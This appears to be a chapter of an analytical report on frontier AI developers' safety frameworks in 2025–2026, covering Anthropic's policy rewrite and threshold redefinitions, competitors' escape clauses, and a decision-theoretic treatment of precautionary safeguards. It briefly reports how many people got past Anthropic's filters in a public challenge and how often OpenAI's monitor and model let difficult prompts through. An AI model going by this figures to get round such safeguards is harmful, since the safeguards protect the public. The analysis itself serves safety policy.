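Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. It had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the existing ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by powerful states is now only a recommendation for the industry. The new version also drops the commitment to pause.

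Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it had only a weak case for asking them to when models were in the "zone of ambiguity". Second, governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. In a report, the research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

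A collective action problem underlies these reasons. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models.

According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have obliged it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. A self-interested developer will demand more evidence before making such a declaration if the required response is more costly. In the example above, making the response ten times as costly would lower the developer's private loss ratio from 5 to 0.5 and raise its break-even probability to 67%.

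Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes the rewrite of Anthropic's policy for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. GovAI mainly worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was real, but a report that admits high risk and still defends deployment will not cause the same alarm. GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding anything in return, and argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

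GovAI nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. It thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. Keeping the commitment and then using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its models added. GovAI preferred an open admission, combined with the new Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals.

The collective action argument supports making commitments conditional on what others do, and some of Anthropic's commitments are conditional in this way. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In such a race, it may proceed on the grounds that its models add little to the risk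 others create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, must both approve.

Anthropic has since redefined two thresholds. In February, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team backed by experts to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. On 26 May, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic narrowed CB-2, explaining that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Its conclusion that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold would have been harder to defend under the February wording. Anthropic still gave the model expanded biological safeguards, so it did not use the new wording to avoid them.

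Anthropic redefined the threshold a second time on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. Under the new definition, a model would not cross the automated research threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and conceded that this had proved difficult to define. The change made the threshold harder to cross, but Anthropic announced in November that it had been crossed. Declaring a crossing no longer obliged Anthropic to pause, which fits GovAI's point about incentives. However, METR had published its own findings five days before the announcement, which may have made it awkward for Anthropic to say nothing.

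### What the frameworks allow when competitors are less careful

All three leading developers let competitors' conduct affect their own safeguards.

| Developer | How competitors count | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It must rigorously confirm the release, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
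| Google | It may accept more remaining risk, or recommend less security, if similar public models have weaker protection | Its internal governance must find the remaining risk acceptable before external release |
| Anthropic | It may argue that its own models add little to the risk from others | It must publish the comparison and its reasoning, and the board and the Trust must approve |

OpenAI argues that another developer's release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve little. Google gives a similar reason, saying that some protections have much less social value unless every relevant developer adopts them. Both are right that restricting one model prevents less harm when other models offer the same help.

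The objection is that each company can then point to the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. OpenAI anticipated the worry about a race to the bottom, so *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the competitor's. Two developers who both kept that promise could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But if a third developer had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs to just above its level, so the least careful company would determine the minimum for everyone.

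OpenAI's conditions also apply only to formal changes in its requirements. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the result. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing what the policy commits the company to do.

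Escape clauses can widen over time, as Anthropic's did. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. Under the 2026 policy, it starts with weaker versions of the most demanding protections and strengthens them if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead.

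### Separating new evidence from escape

Thresholds have to change sometimes, because developers write them before they have seen the models concerned. A revision is justified when the developer has learned something that alters the social calculation, such as how likely an ability is to cause harm or how well a safeguard works. If only the developer's own costs have changed, it is an escape. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

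1. What did the developer learn, and does it concern the danger or only the inconvenience?
2. Does the change follow from that finding and go no further?
3. Would a current or imminent model be treated differently under the old rule?
4. Has the developer also acted on findings that made its rules stricter?

Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which dropped the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, is a good test case. The lower threshold covered a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than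 it would like. The new policy came two weeks later and kept only a version of the higher threshold.

Anthropic had learned that its models were getting close to the threshold and that it could not measure well how close they were. Neither finding is evidence that the ability is less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Poor measurement is a reason to find a clearer test at the same level or to assume that the model has crossed the threshold, not to move to a higher one. The higher threshold also proved hard to measure, since Anthropic revised its definition in both April and July.

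The answer to the third question is more favourable. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and the new policy requires regular Risk Reports that cover much the same ground. The next model would therefore have received similar scrutiny under either policy, though under the new one Anthropic no longer had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On the fourth question, Anthropic added a threshold for sabotage in the same rewrite. The evidence did not justify dropping the lower threshold. Dropping it saved Anthropic little work, and mainly let the company avoid ruling on a threshold that it could no longer confidently say its models were below.

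The fourth question matters because a developer that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten its rules. Google tightened its rules in April 2026. It added lower "tracked" levels, which call for some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and raised its security standard for misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that update, welcomes both changes but notes that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

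In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability after recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Its 2023 rules barred the release of any model that remained at "high" after safeguards. OpenAI's reason for the change was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. That may be correct, but the argument does not depend on how models were rated, so OpenAI could have made it before its models approached the limit.

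The alarm over Astra had a different effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, once models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the revision came late, but the company accepted a substantial disruption to its training while making it.

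### Whether tests should be harder

One remedy for the zone of ambiguity is to make the tests so demanding that a positive result would convince a sceptic. Advocates of harder tests point out that whenever a model passes a test, people can reasonably say that the test was much easier than making a weapon. They propose working backwards from a trial that would settle the matter, much like Karnofsky's limit eval. For example, novices might get three months, $50,000 and a secure laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and half would have only the internet.

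A clear success in such a trial would justify measures that a quiz score cannot, but the trial would miss many dangerous models. Suppose it catches 30% of them and flags one in every 1,000 safe models. With the usual 2% prior, a flagged model is about 86% likely to be dangerous, compared with 14% for the original test. An unflagged model has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, which is above the break-even point at a loss ratio of 100. If the developer restricted only the models that this trial flagged, the total loss over 1,000 models would be about 1,400 units, compared with 498 for the original test.

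The two kinds of test suit different decisions. A company can switch on its own filters with little disruption, so it should act on the 14%. Asking every developer to stop training is far more disruptive. If the loss ratio for that decision is 4, the break-even probability is 20%, so the harder trial would justify the request but the original test would not. Developers therefore need hard tests to persuade others, but waiting for one before protecting their own models demands too much evidence.

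A developer reluctant to act on an alarm can also keep asking for harder tests. Deciding in advance which result would count, including how many novices would have to succeed, protects against this. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A developer could address both concerns by committing to the tests for each model shortly before running them.

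### Commitments and outside judges

A developer can try to protect its future decisions from pressure by committing itself in advance. The commitment works only if the developer loses more by breaking it than by keeping it. In the example with a private ratio of 5, the developer's expected loss is 0.86 units if it restricts a flagged model and 0.70 if it clears the model. A reputational penalty of 0.16 units for breaking the commitment would be enough to make the developer keep it. If the loss from restriction were ten times as large, the expected loss from keeping the commitment would rise to 8.6 units, and the penalty would have to be about 7.9.

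Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible at reasonable cost and implemented them, but it dropped its commitment to pause before the far more expensive levels took effect. Voluntary commitments are therefore most useful for moderately costly safeguards and least reliable for the drastic measures that the greatest dangers might require. Tying those measures to a finding that a model has crossed a threshold also gives the developer a stronger motive to avoid that finding.

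A developer could make its commitments harder to escape by applying any looser rule only to models that begin training after the rule is published. It could still correct its mistakes, but it could not use the change to clear a model that was already close to the threshold. It could also publish each model's result under both the old and new rules. Anthropic already records and explains its changes, but readers have to work out for themselves which models would have been affected.

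Liability would directly raise the developer's private ratio. If courts made the developer pay half the cost of a miss instead of 5%, the ratio would rise to 50 and the break-even probability would fall to about 2%. But no company can pay more than it owns, so liability works least well for the largest catastrophes.

The remaining option is to let somebody else decide. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Its current policy gives outsiders less power. It requires external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to the assessment. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been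 able to request a review and must approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick friendly ones.

Even without a veto, a reviewer can make a misleading reassurance more damaging to the developer, as METR did when it reported that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. A reviewer that could block releases would have more influence, but the public would blame it for dangers it missed, giving it a drug regulator's incentive to restrict too much. To counter this, the law could require it to estimate the losses each restriction would cause as well as the danger it would avert, and to revisit the restriction by a fixed date. The FDA has worked under similar review deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews.

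## Deciding when the evidence is ambiguous

Besides clearing a model or holding it back, a developer or an outside judge can usually choose filters, restricted access or tighter security, which prevent some of the harm and still let most people use the model. The two-way rule gives a single probability at which to switch from clearing a model to holding it back. Adding a middle option replaces that point with a range of probabilities in which the middle option is best, and ambiguous evidence often puts a model in that range.

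### Three options instead of two

Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm if the developer cleared it. Withholding the model prevents all of that harm but costs 1 unit in lost benefits, whether or not the model is dangerous. Partial safeguards cost 0.1 units to run and let a tenth of the harm through. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected total costs are:

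- clearing: 100p
- partial safeguards: 0.1 + 10p
- withholding: 1

A developer that can only clear or withhold should switch from clearing to withholding when p reaches 1%, where both choices have an expected loss of 1 unit. Partial safeguards have an expected loss of 0.1 + 10p, which is lower than the 100p from clearing once p exceeds about 0.11%, and lower than the 1 unit from withholding until p reaches 9%.

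| Probability of danger | Clear | Partial safeguards | Withhold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 1 | Clear |
| 0.45% | 0.45 | 0.145 | 1 | Partial safeguards |
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | Partial safeguards |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | Partial safeguards |
| 14% | 14 | 1.5 | 1 | Withhold |

The middle option, partial safeguards, helps most when the probability of danger is about 1%, where the choice between clearing and withholding the model is hardest. It also makes the decision less sensitive to the estimate of danger. Two evaluators who put the probability at 0.2% and 5% would disagree if clearing and withholding were the only options, but both should accept partial safeguards.

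### When the safeguards work less well

The width of the range depends on how much harm the safeguards stop. The table keeps their running cost at 0.1 units.

| Share of harm stopped | Partial safeguards are cheapest between |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% and 9% |
| 80% | 0.13% and 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% and 1.8% |
| 20% | 0.5% and 1.1% |
| 10% | Nowhere |

At 10% the range disappears, because the safeguards then stop a tenth of the harm while causing a tenth of the losses that withholding would. In general, partial safeguards are worth having only if the share of the harm they stop is larger than the share of withholding's losses they cause.

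Most of the shrinkage is at the upper end, so a developer that overrates its safeguards will usually err by releasing a model it should have withheld, and seldom by using safeguards on one it should have cleared. At a 5% probability of danger, a developer that believes its safeguards stop 90% of the harm expects a loss of 0.6 units. If they really stop half, the expected loss is 2.6 units, compared with 1 unit for withholding the model.

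### Claude Opus 4

Precautionary activation puts the middle option into practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because a model had set off an early warning, or because they could not rule out that further tests would show that the model had crossed the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model was above the relevant capability threshold. It was still running evaluations at the launch. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks,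 including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not approach the threshold.

Anthropic required any model without the higher safeguards to be sufficiently far below the threshold. This made restriction the default when the evidence was uncertain, and that default settled the matter. After its previous model, Anthropic had also decided to prepare the safeguards early so that it could find their faults before it needed them.

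Anthropic accepted some wrongly blocked requests, a moderate increase in computing costs, and the work of running more than 100 security controls. It kept the filters narrow, at first aimed them only at biological weapons, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) rejects measures whose burdens are out of proportion to their benefits, but acknowledges that nobody could confidently quantify the risk. These two positions can both be reasonable because, as the three-option example shows, a developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to justify safeguards that are effective and impose little burden.

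The filters' effectiveness is harder to judge. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the filters on the first question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight questions. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic deployed smaller filters, tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and warned that these changes might make them easier to get around. The decision depends on what share of harm the filters stop, and hours of effort don't measure that directly.

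The safeguards on Opus 4 were provisional, and Anthropic said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passed the corresponding threshold, by then called CB-1. It was still taking the precaution of treating its models as if they did.

### ChatGPT agent

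OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for High capability. OpenAI treated it as High anyway. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked decisive.

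The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored higher than earlier models at correcting laboratory protocols but stayed below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven specialists who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could substantially help graduate students with laboratory experience. They expected it to help inexperienced users less, since those users would still need practical skills, and they noticed errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

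Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. OpenAI did not extend this caution to cybersecurity, where ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 and OpenAI judged it to be below High. OpenAI took the precaution where there were signs of a change in ability, and later repeated it for biology with gpt-5-thinking.

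OpenAI openly accepted blocking more benign requests to catch more dangerous ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor that made the final judgement caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was harmless. These figures would differ on ordinary traffic. The model responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts from specialist testers. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get past both (12% × 16%). If the prompts that get past the model also tend to get past the monitor, the figure could approach 12%. An attacker can also try again, so the share of harm that gets through may be larger than the share of requests that do.

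That share matters because OpenAI would release a model with these safeguards even if it were certain that the model had High capability. In the three-option example, if High capability is certain, partial safeguards have a lower expected loss than withholding only if they stop more than 99.1% of the harm. Different assumed losses would change this figure, but the safeguards would have to stop nearly all of the harm whenever the loss from withholding is small relative to that from a catastrophe. Precautionary activation guards against wrongly clearing a model, but it can still be insufficient if the safeguards are weak.

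### Two defaults for Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic applied both of its biological thresholds to Mythos 5, with opposite defaults. CB-1 concerns helping novices with known weapons, while CB-2 concerns replacing the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

For CB-1, the automated results were strong but uneven. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.22. But in a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, it produced workable designs for only two of ten pathogens. Anthropic classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", based on these scores, expert testers' reports and earlier models' results. It did not try to prove from the scores that the model had crossed the threshold.

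The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a crop-disease exercise like the Mythos 5.1 one described earlier, but with six teams instead of five. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. As in the Mythos 5.1 exercise, every team used the model, so there was no control group.

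However, Mythos 5, like its successor, rarely offered new ideas, and it tended to carry out flawed plans even after noticing the flaws. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan biological attacks, and testers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also gave less weight to good test scores because models often do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It concluded that Mythos 5 was close to but below the CB-2 threshold, though it acknowledged that the model might already be able to replace world-class specialists in a few areas.

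Anthropic applied safeguards for both thresholds. Fable 5 kept the existing filters against known weapons and added the broad biology filters described earlier. The added filters gave some protection if Anthropic's CB-2 verdict was wrong, but Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, so the safeguards may be weakest against some of the people it mainly covers.

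### When one missing step is enough

Thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards a finding of "not crossed", according to an argument published in June 2026, soon after the Mythos 5 verdict. To show that a model has crossed, an evaluator needs evidence that the model could support almost the whole process of making a weapon, and nobody can ethically run that process from start to finish. One missing or uncertain step is enough to show that it has not. Even an evaluator acting in good faith can therefore find every partial result suggestive but insufficient.

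The bias could be strong. Suppose making a weapon takes six steps, a model can help enough with all of them, and each test detects the model's ability to help with its step 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, all six will be positive only 26% of the time. An evaluator who requires six positive results will wrongly find the model below the threshold 74% of the time.

The argument is weaker when testers have shown that the model cannot help with an essential step, because a team that cannot complete that step will fail however much help it gets with the others. But a step that nobody could test has not been shown to be missing, and someone on the team may be able to do a step that the model cannot. Better tools can also close some gaps. For example, Anthropic expected that better prompting and software could probably reduce how often Mythos 5 invented citations and lost track of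 constraints in long sessions.

The CB-1 verdict also shows that the bias is avoidable. Testers face the same ethical limits for CB-1, yet Anthropic assumes a model has crossed that threshold unless it has compelling evidence otherwise. If Anthropic had used the same default for CB-2, Mythos 5 might well have counted as above the threshold. Much of the bias therefore comes from the choice of default, which a developer can change without creating new thresholds.

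### Intermediate warning levels

The same argument includes a proposal to keep the main thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves in a trial or how often people have to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level and have to justify any decision not to escalate. At present, when a model falls short of the threshold, safeguards like the extra filters on Fable 5 are at the developer's discretion.

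Earlier triggers would also produce more false alarms. In the example of 1,000 models above, moving from the original cutoff to the lower one catches about two more dangerous models and flags about 127 more safe ones. A model that falls between the two cutoffs has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. Withholding all of these models would be wasteful, but partial safeguards suit them well.

Whether a developer needs the extra warning level depends on how much loss those safeguards cause. If the loss is 0.1 units, they are worth applying to every model in the example, including those below both cutoffs, which still have a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. A warning level would then add nothing. If the loss is 0.5 units and the safeguards still stop 90% of the harm, they are the best choice only for models with about a 0.6% to 5% chance of being dangerous. The developer should then clear the models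 below the lower cutoff, safeguard those in between and withhold the rest. Anthropic has similarly put its narrow filters on all its recent frontier models. Its broad biology filters disrupt far more work and would benefit from a separate trigger.

The proposed measurements would not always agree. If the graders of the Mythos 5 exercise were right, the model cut months of work to two days, which would set off almost any trigger based on time saved. But reviewers also had to make it revise or retract its plans repeatedly, so a trigger based on human correction might not have gone off. Someone would still have to decide which measurement counts, but committing to that decision before testing would at least prevent the developer from choosing after seeing the results.

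### Margins and staged access

An early-warning margin is the gap between the level at which a developer starts to act and the level at which the model becomes dangerous. It gives the developer time to detect the rise in ability and put safeguards in place. If scores rise by three points a month, the developer tests every four months and new safeguards take two months to build, scores could rise by 18 points between one test and the day the safeguards are ready. The warning should therefore come at least 18 points below the danger level. Faster progress requires a wider margin, which causes more false alarms. Testing more often or preparing safeguards in advance allows a narrower one.

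Anthropic's old requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" a threshold set a safety margin without quantifying it. Anthropic made this margin more useful by preparing for ASL-3 before Opus 4 was finished. Preparation is less burdensome than restriction and does not interrupt anyone's work, so a developer can begin it at a lower probability of danger.

Staged access limits harm while the developer learns more. If a model first goes to 2% of users, and potential attackers are spread evenly across all users, a dangerous model does about 2% of the harm it would do in a full release over the same period. Vetting should reduce the harm further, but it also makes the first stage less informative about misuse, because the people who pass are the least likely to attempt it. A few months of use by trusted laboratories without incidents is good evidence about the model's usefulness and everyday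 faults, but only weak evidence about what an attacker could do with it.

### When another test is worth the delay

The value of information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after a further test. The test is worth running if this value exceeds the expense of the test plus any loss from delay.

Suppose quick tests leave a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, and a deeper test would catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Without the deeper test, partial safeguards are the best of the original three options, with an expected loss of 0.3 units. A developer who ran the test would withhold the 11.4% of models it flags and use partial safeguards for the rest. This would lower the expected loss to about 0.243 units, so the test result is worth about 0.057 units.

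Now suppose the model will be useful for a year, and that losses from withholding it and harm both build up evenly over that time. Each month of withholding then means a loss of a twelfth of a unit.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release with partial safeguards, no further test | 0.30 |
| Withhold for three months during the test, then decide | 0.43 |
| Release with partial safeguards, test for three months, then decide | 0.26 |

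Holding the model back for the test is worthwhile only if the test takes less than about four weeks. Testing while the partial safeguards are running is worthwhile for much longer, provided the test itself costs less than 0.04 units. This plan requires that the model can be withdrawn after a bad result, so it does not work for a model whose weights have been published.

The middle option also makes testing less valuable. If the developer could only clear or withhold, it would withhold every model at 2%, and the same test would be worth 0.49 units instead of 0.057. Anthropic similarly says of its own assessments that once it has the safeguards for a threshold in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed that threshold, and that it may analyse the question in less detail. This is sound as long as the safeguards work, but if they fail, the developer also knows less about what the model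 can do.

The evaluation of Opus 5 is a harder case. Anthropic ran only automated tests and skipped expert testing and human trials, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. Opus 5 slightly outscored Mythos 5 on several of those tests, including the virology questions with images, but did worse when it had to learn from earlier attempts, and Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Repeating the human trials would have been expensive and might have shown nothing new, but the results could have changed the decision about which filters Opus 5 needed. Opus 5 answers many of the biology requests that Fable 5's broad filters block, so evidence that it matched Mythos 5 would have raised the question of whether it needed those filters too.

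*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden, and choosing a lighter one if the burden is clearly disproportionate. The burden depends partly on the developer's size and on how far the developer created its own constraints. For example, a company that chose an early launch date has a weak case for skipping a test because time is short. The paper also recommends basing the choice of test on the latest risk estimate and the confidence in it, which favours deeper tests for models near a threshold.

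### When to stop waiting

Governments face the same problem on a longer timescale. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. It is more useful to ask when another month of evidence stops being worth the risk of waiting than to treat the dilemma as a choice between two mistakes.

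Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how the model is deployed in the meantime. At a 2% probability of danger, a year of unrestricted release in the three-option example has an expected loss of 2 units, or about 0.17 a month. A year behind partial safeguards has an expected loss of 0.3 units, or 0.025 a month. A developer can therefore wait nearly seven times as long with the safeguards on for the same expected loss. People who call for waiting often don't specify whether the model would be restricted in the meantime.

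Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the potential harm is severe. It defers some risks that do not seem plausible with foreseeable improvements in AI, because later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better response. This division is sensible if the developer will notice when a deferred risk becomes plausible and will have time to respond, so deferred risks also need a margin.

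The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that early-warning systems can ease the dilemma. Some require safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the first kind allows the release and the second blocks it. A government that adopts either has therefore decided in advance what to do if waiting for more evidence produces no clear answer.

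Governments also have to allow for their own delays. Bengio and colleagues point out that major laws typically take years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. If a law takes two years, a legislature that starts work when the evidence becomes conclusive will be at least two years late. It can reduce that delay by starting with measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, safety evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures in some form. These measures are useful whether or not the danger is real, and they are easier to reverse than a ban.

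A precaution also needs an end point. In the three-option example, a developer should remove the partial safeguards only when the probability of danger drops below 0.11%. One negative result from the deeper test lowers it from 2% to 0.45%, which is not enough. A second, independent negative result would lower it to about 0.10%, just below the threshold. A developer could publish that condition when it switches the safeguards on. Without an end condition, it has little reason to finish the evaluation, and a stronger model may arrive before anyone learns whether the previous model needed the safeguards.
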